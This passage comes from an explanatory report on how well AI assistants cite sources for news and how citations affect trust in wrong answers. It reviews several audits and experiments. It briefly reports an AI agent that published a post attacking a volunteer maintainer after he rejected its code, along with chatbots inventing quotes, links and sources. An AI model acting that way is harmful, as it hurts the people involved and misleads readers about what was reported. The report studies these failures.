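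To settle the question for a current tool, researchers would need ordinary subscriptions and the right to publish whatever they found. They could draw most of the questions from law firms' search records, which would answer Thomson Reuters' objection, and add some about recently overruled cases and points on which no authority exists. Scorers would judge whether each cited source supports the claim, is still good law and binds the relevant court, and would search for contrary cases. Lawyers would then write memos from the answers, some checking every source and others only spot-checking, and the researchers would count the serious errors left in each group's memos.

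They would also have to repeat the test often. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation describes a product only as it was when tested. Vendors could help by allowing automated testing, which LexisNexis's terms prohibited when Magesh and colleagues ran their study.

The right comparison is with research done without AI, and the students' unaided work contained four hallucinations. If memos written with spot checks contained no more serious errors than the unaided work, a firm could reasonably use the tool with spot checks for the kinds of question in the test.

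## Whether citations hold up in news

A news organization can lose readers when an AI tool misstates its reporting, whereas a court loses very little when a tool misstates its decision. If a chatbot credits a false claim to the BBC, the reader is misinformed and the BBC may get the blame. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, cites audience research in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

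Errors can also harm the people in a story. In one answer from the study, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it unfair to the police and thought it would have led to a complaint if the BBC had published it.

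### The Tow Center test

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran the best-known test of AI citations in news, published in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers chose 20 publishers and drew ten articles at random from each. They copied an excerpt from every article, picking text that brought up the original within the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Then they gave the excerpts to eight AI search tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address.

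That made 1,600 queries, or 200 per tool. An answer was fully correct only if it had the right article, publisher and URL. An answer with some of these right and others wrong counted as partially incorrect.

Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signaled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times, and Gemini gave a completely correct answer only once. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid version of Perplexity and the more expensive Grok 3 got more answers right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

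Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses contained invented or broken links. Grok 3 often named the right article but made up its address, so its 94% error rate probably overstates how often it failed to identify the article. A reader who has the correct headline can still search for the article.

Licensing deals, which typically give an AI company direct access to a publisher's articles, didn't guarantee better citations. *Time* had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. *Time*'s chief operating officer said the AI companies intended to present the magazine's work accurately but hadn't promised to always do so.

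Few readers need to trace an anonymous excerpt, and the test doesn't measure whether the citations in an ordinary answer support its claims. The researchers also ran each query only once. The test is better evidence about whether the tools decline to answer when they can't find an article, and most of them guessed instead.

### The EBU and BBC study

The broadcasters' study is closer to ordinary use. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "Who is the Pope?" Journalists at the broadcasters reviewed 2,709 answers.

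At least one significant fault appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing faults were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. These were claims that the cited source doesn't support, answers with no sources, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from. Significant accuracy faults affected 20%.

| Assistant (mid-2025) | Any significant fault | Significant fault of sourcing |
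|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini alone produced more than half of the sourcing faults, while the other three had such faults in about 18% of their answers on average. But Gemini was about as accurate as the others, with all four having significant accuracy faults in 18% to 22% of their answers. Agnoli and colleagues found a similar mismatch between sourcing and accuracy in Google's health overviews.

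Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most people wouldn't include that request, and it may have pushed the assistants toward poor sources. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as the broadcaster's reporting, and linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The reviewers were also judging how AI products treated their own employers' work, and the EBU has used the results to press for regulation. Independent reviewers might have rated fewer faults as significant, although many of the published examples are hard to excuse.

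Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's garbage collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity gave a list of "Key Quotes." One, from a city council spokesperson, seems to be invented. In another, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions," which keeps the meaning but isn't what she said. In another answer, ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal to President Zelensky, although the cited page named the right speaker.

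AI assistants' answers about news appear to have improved since the BBC ran a similar test on its own in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. Accuracy faults fell from 31% to 25%, but that could be due to chance. Three of the four assistants were paid versions in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress. Sourcing faults fell to between 10% and 15% for every assistant except Gemini, whose rate stayed at about 47%.

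The EBU (2025) called this the second round of the research and said it was looking for ways to continue on a rolling basis. It doesn't appear to have published a third round.

### Audits from 2026

Later audits cover newer models, but they measure different things. In May 2026, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reported on 12,542 answers from four chatbots. The company used AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time. The judges found a factual error in about 30% of the answers. The rate was about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. For answers about elections, the rate was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

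Claude also had the highest average score for the quality of its sources, so citing good sources didn't keep false claims out of its answers. Many of the errors were small, such as a stock price that was off by a few dollars, but some were misattributions. Claude credited two quotes by Adelita Grijalva in an NPR story to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. News stories usually give only a surname after the first mention, so a passage from the middle of the article may not have shown which Grijalva was speaking.

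The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Full Fact published its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. It covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency (which includes citing good sources), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

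Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated policies as current or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, and some attributed claims to sources more clearly than others. Asking daily also showed that a chatbot can answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. One-time tests miss this inconsistency, and a reader who checks one answer learns little about the answer someone else gets on a different day.

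In an earlier, less favorable analysis from August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, in some cases after the charity had published its fact checks.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has the longest series of tests. It asks chatbots about false claims already in circulation, so its figures aren't error rates for ordinary news questions. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reproduces NewsGuard's finding that leading chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, which explains only part of the increase. In 2024 the chatbots were wrong on about 26% of the questions they answered, so answering every question with the same accuracy would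 have raised the rate only to about 26%.

Web search probably caused some of the rest. Chatbots had begun to search and cite sources by then, but Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that they drew on unreliable sites and sometimes mistook Russian imitations for established newspapers. By January 2026 the rate had fallen to just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

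NewsGuard's August 2026 test used only pro-China claims. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk these claims 24% of the time, while seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, and the test counted refusals as failures, so neither figure is comparable with the earlier series.

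### Chatbots against search engines

Unlike these audits, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also examines what readers would have found without a chatbot. NPR (the American public radio network) and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In July 2026 the researchers put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

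The chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article that AI drafted and people edited, reports that chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Nearly a fifth of the chatbot answers fell in between, and NPR called these muddled. Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), meaning that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

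This is good evidence that a chatbot with web search can be a better place to start than a page of links. It is the only test here that compares chatbots with a realistic alternative, and the alternative did worse. The chatbots' lead is somewhat uncertain because the 300 results come from 15 stories, and one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. But the search engines were scored by a different rule that favored them, since they passed if one good link appeared anywhere on the page, whether or not anyone would click on it. The chatbots' advantage in practice may therefore be larger.

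The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. They debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries did fairly well, while Bing's failed most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses included useful context and links.

NPR judged the gist of each answer and didn't check every sentence, so its results are less informative about citations. The AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. Such sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its other answers. One answer from Meta AI harmed both the reader and a publisher. It wrongly credited the French magazine *Le Point* with reporting that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Pro-Russian sites had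 spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

NPR also cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that more than four in ten cited statements lacked support for health questions. The two teams used different questions and different judges, and their results differ so much that neither should be quoted as the error rate for Google's summaries.

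### When newsrooms publish the errors

Journalists use these tools too, and news outlets can end up publishing the tools' mistakes under their own names. On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which don't exist. One of the ten was *Tidewater Dreams*, a novel it credited to Isabel Allende. The newspaper told readers that an outside company, King Features, had supplied the supplement and that the newsroom had neither written nor approved it. The freelancer who compiled the list admitted that he had used AI and hadn't checked the results. Anyone who looked up the titles in a library catalog would have found the problem within minutes.

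In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. He had rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a post attacking him. An editor's note acknowledged that the article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The quotations supposedly came from his blog. One of the reporters later explained that he had used AI tools to help pull quotes from the blog and had ended up with paraphrases.

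Searching Shambaugh's blog for each quotation would have helped here, but a catalog would not have, because he and his blog are both real. The same kind of check would have taken slightly longer for the *New York Times*'s misquotation of Pierre Poilievre, because it meant comparing the words with a recording or transcript of his speech.

These checks are among the easiest in journalism, and software could do the first two. Ars Technica already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it was labeled as a demonstration, but the rule didn't require anyone to open the blog. Training reporters would be less likely to prevent a case like the *Sun-Times* one, because the newspaper had bought the pages from a supplier it trusted.

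### Moving stories and closed sources

News changes faster than case law or clinical guidelines. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake was two months old by then, but articles from its first days were still online with much lower figures. An answer can cite one of them accurately and still be wrong by thousands. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates into a single misleading account. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

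News sites also rewrite pages as events develop. A claim that matched the cited page at noon may not match it by six, so a reader who opens the link that evening could wrongly conclude that the chatbot made it up. Including a dated copy of the passage with the citation would prevent this.

Many news stories appear on several sites, so a chatbot may cite a copy rather than the original. In the Tow Center test, Perplexity Pro cited versions of *Texas Tribune* articles on other sites for three of ten excerpts, although Perplexity and the *Tribune* were partners. *USA Today* blocked the crawler that collects pages for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT cited the Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article. Such a citation can fully support an answer and still send credit and visitors to the wrong publisher. As with retracted papers, the copy may also lack a later correction.

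Paywalls make even accurate citations hard to use. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the magazine blocks Perplexity's crawler. A reader without a subscription who followed those links would reach a paywall. Another claim in Gemini's answer about Musk relied on a Wikipedia page, which in turn cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article.

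Anonymous sources limit what readers can verify. Suppose a newspaper reports that, according to two unnamed officials, a minister plans to resign. A reader can confirm that the newspaper printed this, but only the reporter and perhaps an editor know who the officials are. If a chatbot shortens the report to "the minister plans to resign," the link still works, but the reader loses the one clue that the claim might be weak. Citing five outlets doesn't help if four of them were repeating the first. Counting citations wouldn't reveal the repetition, so someone would have to trace the story back to the original report.

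### How to measure improvement

The audits suggest that assistants have improved since early 2025, but they can't show by how much, because hardly any two used the same questions, products and definition of failure. The simplest remedy is to repeat the old tests on current tools. Anyone could do this with the Tow Center's test, since its data is published, ideally using new excerpts from the same 20 publishers in case the original ones are now in training data.

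The EBU study needs more changes, since the right answers to many of its questions have changed. A third round could keep the same kinds of question and the same scoring rules, but ask for a particular broadcaster's material in only half of the prompts. Reviewers shouldn't know which assistant wrote an answer, and some should come from outside the broadcasters. They should score whether the cited page supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true, and save a copy of each cited page when the assistant answers.

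With about 680 answers per assistant, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sourcing faults from 15% to 10% if every answer were independent. The answers aren't independent, because the same 30 questions recur in 14 languages, so adding questions would help more than adding broadcasters. Asking each question on several days, as Full Fact does, would help separate real progress from day-to-day variation. The study should also put the same questions to ordinary search engines and have people read the results under a time limit, because an assistant with faults in a quarter of its answers might still leave readers better informed than ten minutes of searching. For the outlets an assistant cites, the most important figure would be how often it credits them with something they never reported.

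## What citations do to trust in wrong answers

People disagree about whether links help readers reject wrong answers or make those answers more convincing, and counting faulty citations doesn't settle the question. Four controlled experiments, with more than 10,000 participants in total, address it, but their results seem to conflict. In two, links raised trust, apparently even when the links were bad. In another, links led people to accept fewer wrong answers. In the largest, source labels made almost no difference.

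### Ratings of trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website. The site passed the questions to ChatGPT and cut the answers to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. The software found pages to cite by searching Google for the finished answer. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, it replaced the results with web addresses from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

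Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, which is evidence against the idea that people trust cited answers more because each link adds another endorsement. Chatbots that cited more tended to win votes on Miroyan and colleagues' comparison website, but those voters saw two answers side by side.

After adjusting for age, education and other traits, Ding and colleagues estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. They write in the abstract that trust rose "even when the citations were random," but they don't properly test this. Combining the two estimates suggests that trust was about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, while working back from the group averages suggests about 0.26.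 Neither calculation shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

The only direct comparison covers random citations that people checked by moving the mouse over the number to see the web address. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a small difference that could well be due to chance. The comparison is also biased, because people tend to check answers they already doubt, and it doesn't show whether random citations raise trust among people who don't check them. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so all the differences look more certain than they are. Nobody scored the answers for correctness, so the experiment can't separate trust in wrong answers from trust in right ones.

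*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) had more control because everyone saw the same nine answers from Google's AI search, on topics including gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Of the 4,927 US adults in the experiment, 785 saw the answers with clickable links and 814 saw the same text with nothing added. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

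Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. These increases were a little over half the size of the drops from highlighting uncertain statements in color. In one check, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the groups 500 times and found differences this large about 3% of the time for trust and 4% for sharing. Links probably raise trust in such answers, but only slightly.

People trusted answers with faulty links about as much as answers with good ones. For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral prepared a second version with a faulty link, and each person in the links group saw three of these. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the faulty link, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that references lend answers a "veneer of rigor."

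Li and Aral replaced only one link in each faulty version, though, using a broken link in five answers and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Someone who opened a different link, or none, had no reason to react. The text was also identical in both versions, so a broken link wasn't a sign that the answer was wrong. The experiment shows that people overlook or forgive one bad link, but it didn't test how they would treat an answer whose links were all bad.

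Two of the nine answers contained errors that came from Google's system rather than the researchers. The answer about fighting inflation included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation," so anyone who read the title could have spotted the mistake. People still trusted this answer more with links than without. The other answer recommended a tetanus booster every ten years only for people aged 19 to 26, but the cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. Links did not significantly change trust in that answer. The inflation answer is the closest result in the four experiments to what critics fear, but it is a single example.

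In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with source icons, a signal of the chatbot's confidence, both, or neither. Participants could not open the icons, so any effect the icons had must have come from seeing them, not from reading the sources.

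Participants didn't trust answers with source icons significantly more than plain answers. The choice of icon or signal accounted for only 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in their ratings. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. One of the wrong answers gave the starting dose of a drug as 500 milligrams twice a day, when the correct dose was 100.

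The researchers then told participants whether the chatbot had been right. After that, the icons and signals no longer affected trust, and correctness accounted for nearly half of the variation in trust. This is unsurprising, because a reader who already knows that an answer is wrong doesn't need a source to reveal the error. The result is of little use for judging harm, since a patient may not learn that an answer was wrong until after taking the dose.

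People trusted medical answers less than the others, whichever icon or signal they saw. The gap between medicine and gardening was about a quarter of a standard deviation, larger than any difference in trust between the icons and signals. But among people who saw a confidence signal, Warren and colleagues found no sign that participants lowered their trust in wrong medical answers more than in right ones. The paper averages the effects of source icons over right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the icons made wrong answers in particular more convincing.

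### Wrong answers that people accepted

Unlike those participants, the people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) had to decide on an answer. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta," a fictional chatbot, but the researchers didn't tell them it was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with three links, a paragraph of explanation, both or neither. Participants could open the links but had to promise not to search the web themselves.

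The results below show how many of Theta's answers people adopted as their own.

| What Theta provided | Right answers accepted, out of 100 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67 | 78 |
| Answer and links | 73 | 68 |
| Answer and explanation | 78 | 83 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80 | 77 |

When answers came without an explanation, people accepted about 78 of every 100 wrong answers without links and 68 with them. With 308 participants, the true reduction could be from about 3 to 17 in 100. Links also led people to accept more right answers, so they didn't simply make people more suspicious. If people accept fewer wrong answers, there is less harm even if the chatbot makes just as many errors.

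The last two rows are more realistic because most chatbots explain their answers. In those rows, links reduced the number of wrong answers accepted from 83 to 77, a smaller drop that by itself could be due to chance. A wrong answer with both an explanation and links was about as convincing as one with neither, so links may do little more than cancel out the persuasion an explanation adds.

Opening the links seems to have helped, but people who did so still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time. When Theta was wrong and provided links, people who opened at least one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who opened none. When Theta was wrong and provided no links, people got the question right about 20% of the time. People who open links may also be more careful in general, so opening the links may not explain all of the improvement.

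Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the 78 in 100 isn't an estimate of how often chatbot errors fool people. Many participants probably leaned toward the wrong answer before they saw Theta's, which would explain why they accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer. Some of their apparent reliance on the chatbot was agreement with what they already believed.

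People accepted the fewest wrong answers when Theta gave links without an explanation, but removing explanations could do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and people respond as they did to Theta. For every 1,000 questions, keeping the links but removing the explanation would lead people to accept about 9 fewer wrong answers and reject about 59 more right ones. This would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were nearly seven times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for a drug dose but not for a question about Brazil.

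### Explanations and false trust

In a May 2026 experiment, people had no way to verify an AI's answers. They accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they were shown explanations or the model's reasoning. AI-written explanations had a similar effect in Irons and colleagues' study of science news. In the May experiment, only arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

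An explanation, unlike a source, usually comes from the model that made the mistake. If a model wrongly answers that a drug is safe in pregnancy, its explanation will tend to give reasons why the drug is safe. A page written by someone else doesn't depend on the model's error, so it may contradict the answer.

Explanations can expose an error if they contain something that conflicts with the answer. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil began with yes, then gave the country's population as 213 million, which is about half of the 430 million it gave for the continent. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People accepted about 70% of wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. But the gap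 was about as large as the reduction that links produced.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments differed in what was wrong, what the sources contained and what participants had to do.

| Experiment | Were the answers wrong? | Sources | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Nobody scored them | Search results, or random web addresses | Rated trust |
| Li and Aral | Two of nine contained errors | Working links, or a set with one bad link | Rated trust and willingness to share |
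| Kim and colleagues | Half, by design | Real, relevant and mostly accurate pages | Chose an answer |
| Warren and colleagues | Some, by design | Icons that nobody could open | Rated trust, accuracy and general impression |

Part of the disagreement arises because some experiments measured ratings and another measured decisions. Kim and colleagues measured both. When wrong answers had no explanation, adding links raised people's rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.4. Yet people accepted fewer of the wrong answers. If Kim and colleagues had collected only the ratings, they might have concluded, like Li and Aral, that links make answers more credible regardless of quality.

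Some of that increase is trivial, because a bare "yes" offers no justification and three links offer a little. The confidence ratings also include people who had read a source and rejected Theta's answer, and who had good reason to feel sure. Still, the results show that higher ratings don't necessarily mean people will act on more wrong answers.

Citations don't always raise ratings of wrong answers, though. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two experiments on chatbots that make claims about a dataset. Each citation led to a window showing the steps and results behind the claim. Compared with no explanation, citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. For incorrect claims, they also worked better than showing the computer code, probably because the window was easier to understand.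 These participants rated accuracy, so whether a study measures ratings or decisions can't fully explain why results differ.

The content of the sources probably matters more. Kim and colleagues tested whether people use good citations to find a defect in the answer. In their experiment, a wrong answer came with mostly accurate pages on the right subject, so a person who opened one had a good chance of finding that it contradicted Theta's answer. Li and Aral tested whether people react to a defect in the citations. Readers can't learn that an answer is wrong from a broken link or a page about another subject, although an off-topic page may make a careful reader suspicious.

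The sources in Kim and colleagues' study were also unusually favorable to the case for citations. ChatGPT wrote Theta's answers and Perplexity, a separate AI search engine, supplied the links, so the wrong answers weren't based on the pages beside them. An ordinary retrieval system's mistakes may match its cited pages more closely, in which case a reader who opened a page like the bixonimania preprints or the old aspirin guideline would only find the same error there.

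It isn't clear how often a wrong answer cites a source that contradicts it. In the medical tests of citation support, cited passages often didn't include the whole claim but almost never contradicted it. But most of those claims were probably true, so the tests don't show whether the sources would contradict false ones.

Whether people have something to decide also seems to matter. When Theta's answer was wrong and had no explanation, people spent an average of 30 seconds longer on the question if it had links. In Li and Aral's experiment, links added about six seconds per answer, which is enough time to notice a link but hardly enough to read a page. People who only have to say what they think of an answer may reasonably treat the links as part of its appearance.

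Participants in both experiments received a flat fee, so even those in Kim and colleagues' experiment had less reason to check than a lawyer about to sign a brief. That could make links look less useful than they are in professional work. Banning web searches would make links look more useful, because they became the only way to check. Someone at home who doubts an uncited answer can search for it, which would shrink the advantage of links.

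The results are compatible if links make an answer slightly more credible to people who only glance at it, but help people who have a reason to check and a source that contradicts the answer. This explanation is plausible but relies heavily on one experiment with 308 people. The evidence for false assurance is also weaker than it first appears, because it consists of small changes in ratings of answers that mostly weren't shown to be wrong. None of the four experiments found that citations led people to act on more wrong answers, but none systematically paired wrong answers with sources that seemed to support them, which is where critics would most expect that effect.

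### Doctors, lawyers and journalists

All four experiments recruited members of the public, and none tested professionals on questions from their own work. In Li and Aral's experiment, about 8% of the people who saw links (roughly 64) worked in healthcare. The survey didn't separate doctors from other healthcare workers, such as receptionists, and the answers they rated were about gun control. Another 11% worked in arts and media, a category that doesn't single out journalists. Links raised trust less among graduates than among people without a college degree, but this is weak evidence that professionals are harder to sway, because a degree in one subject doesn't help much with errors in another.

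*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians considered written dermatology cases with advice from an AI system called CORA. Physicians who judged that a citation supported the advice were more likely to follow it, even when the advice was wrong, so medical training evidently didn't stop them from seeing support for bad advice.

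This doesn't prove that the citations caused the doctors to follow the advice. A doctor who already agreed with CORA may have judged its citations more generously, and the researchers asked doctors to rate the citations' support for the advice but didn't vary that support. CORA was also seldom wrong, so the estimates for bad advice are imprecise. The researchers also argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong recommendation. That is too strong, since a superseded guideline could support one, so some doctors may have read their sources correctly and still ended up with bad advice.

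Explanations can mislead doctors too. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't eliminate the harm. In another study it describes, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Both studies tested explanations rather than citations, but they give reason to doubt that expertise alone protects people from persuasive presentation.

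Warnings may not help much either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Adding the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how readily the students took its advice. In another experiment, on misinformation, telling people that AI was an unreliable source made them more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the false claims they read. Measuring only their skepticism would have made the warning look effective.

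The review classifies only six of its 18 studies as examining whether people verify an answer, and only two as examining skepticism. If links reduce the number of wrong answers accepted from 78 to 68, more people may have doubted the answer, more of the doubters may have opened a source, or more of those who opened one may have understood it. A hospital would need to know which, because it could respond to increased doubt with training on where the tool tends to fail, to increased checking by making sources quicker to open, and to better understanding by highlighting the relevant passage.

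Blanchard and colleagues also point out that no study in their review varied the subject matter to see whether people scrutinize some kinds of answer more than others. Warren and colleagues' experiment did, and participants were more wary of medical answers. But because they only gave their opinions, the experiment doesn't show whether that wariness would have led anyone to check the answers.

### An experiment that would decide the dispute

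The medical trial proposed earlier would vary how sources appear, but settling this dispute also requires varying their content. The dermatology paper outlines most of that design. Researchers would pair both correct and incorrect advice with a source that supports it, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no source. Each participant could see all eight combinations once.

In law, the incorrect advice might be that a client can still enforce a contract clause. The supporting source would be a decision that a later court overruled. The topic-matching source would be a current decision about the same kind of clause that settles a different point. The contradicting source would be the ruling that made the clause unenforceable. Doctors could work with treatment decisions, and journalists with decisions about whether to publish or cut a claim.

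A future study should require half of its participants to make a decision and ask the other half only to rate the advice. If links raise the ratings of wrong advice but make the deciding group less likely to accept it, the choice of measure explains much of the disagreement between Li and Aral's findings and those of Kim and colleagues. The researchers should record who opened a source, who doubted the advice and who found the error. Asking about doubt could prompt people to check, so only some participants should be asked about it before they decide.

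The most informative result would be how often people accept incorrect advice when its cited source covers the same topic but doesn't support it. If they accepted that advice more often than the same advice without a source, critics would have the evidence they now lack that citations increase trust in wrong answers. If they accepted it no more often, and rejected more of the advice that a source contradicted, the case for verifiable answers would be much stronger.

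Both effects might be real, and then the net effect of citations would depend on what kinds of source AI tools provide. Suppose people accept 80% of wrong answers that have no source, 65% of those with a source that contradicts the answer, and 85% of those with a source that only matches the topic. If every wrong answer came with one of those two kinds of source, citations would reduce the number accepted only if more than a quarter of the sources contradicted the answer. Researchers could estimate the real share by collecting wrong answers from current medical, legal and news tools and having experts read the cited pages.

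The experiment would need about 310 people making decisions in each profession, roughly the number in Kim and colleagues' study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 78% to 68% in the acceptance of wrong advice. Detecting a fall half as large would take nearly 1,200.

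## Who checks the sources, and what makes checking easier

A source can expose a wrong answer only if somebody looks at it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened at least one link 22% to 28% of the time, even though they had a question to answer and no other way to look it up. Outside the laboratory, people seem to open sources much less often.

### How often people open a source

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates question nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. The researchers recorded how often the students hovered over a reference, which often brings up a preview, and how often they clicked on one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still satisfied, mostly rating the answers above 4 out of 5.

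These students had a reason to check sources because their task was to judge accuracy. But the study is very small, and its main text doesn't specify whether the rates are shares of answers or of references. The difference matters because ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so clicking 12% of them would mean opening about one source per answer, which is a respectable rate.

Biswas and Lin found that chatbots invoke authorities far more often than they give web addresses. They also had a language model classify the user's next message in 489,283 exchanges from their two collections of conversations. When an answer contained something to check, the user questioned it ("What is your source?") or disputed it 28.7% of the time.

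That rate probably overstates how skeptical people are. The analysis covers only answers that got a reply, so it misses people who read an answer, believed it and left. The skepticism was also concentrated in some conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed about 71% of answers or more. Users who ask a chatbot "Are you sure?" are also consulting the same system that made the claim.

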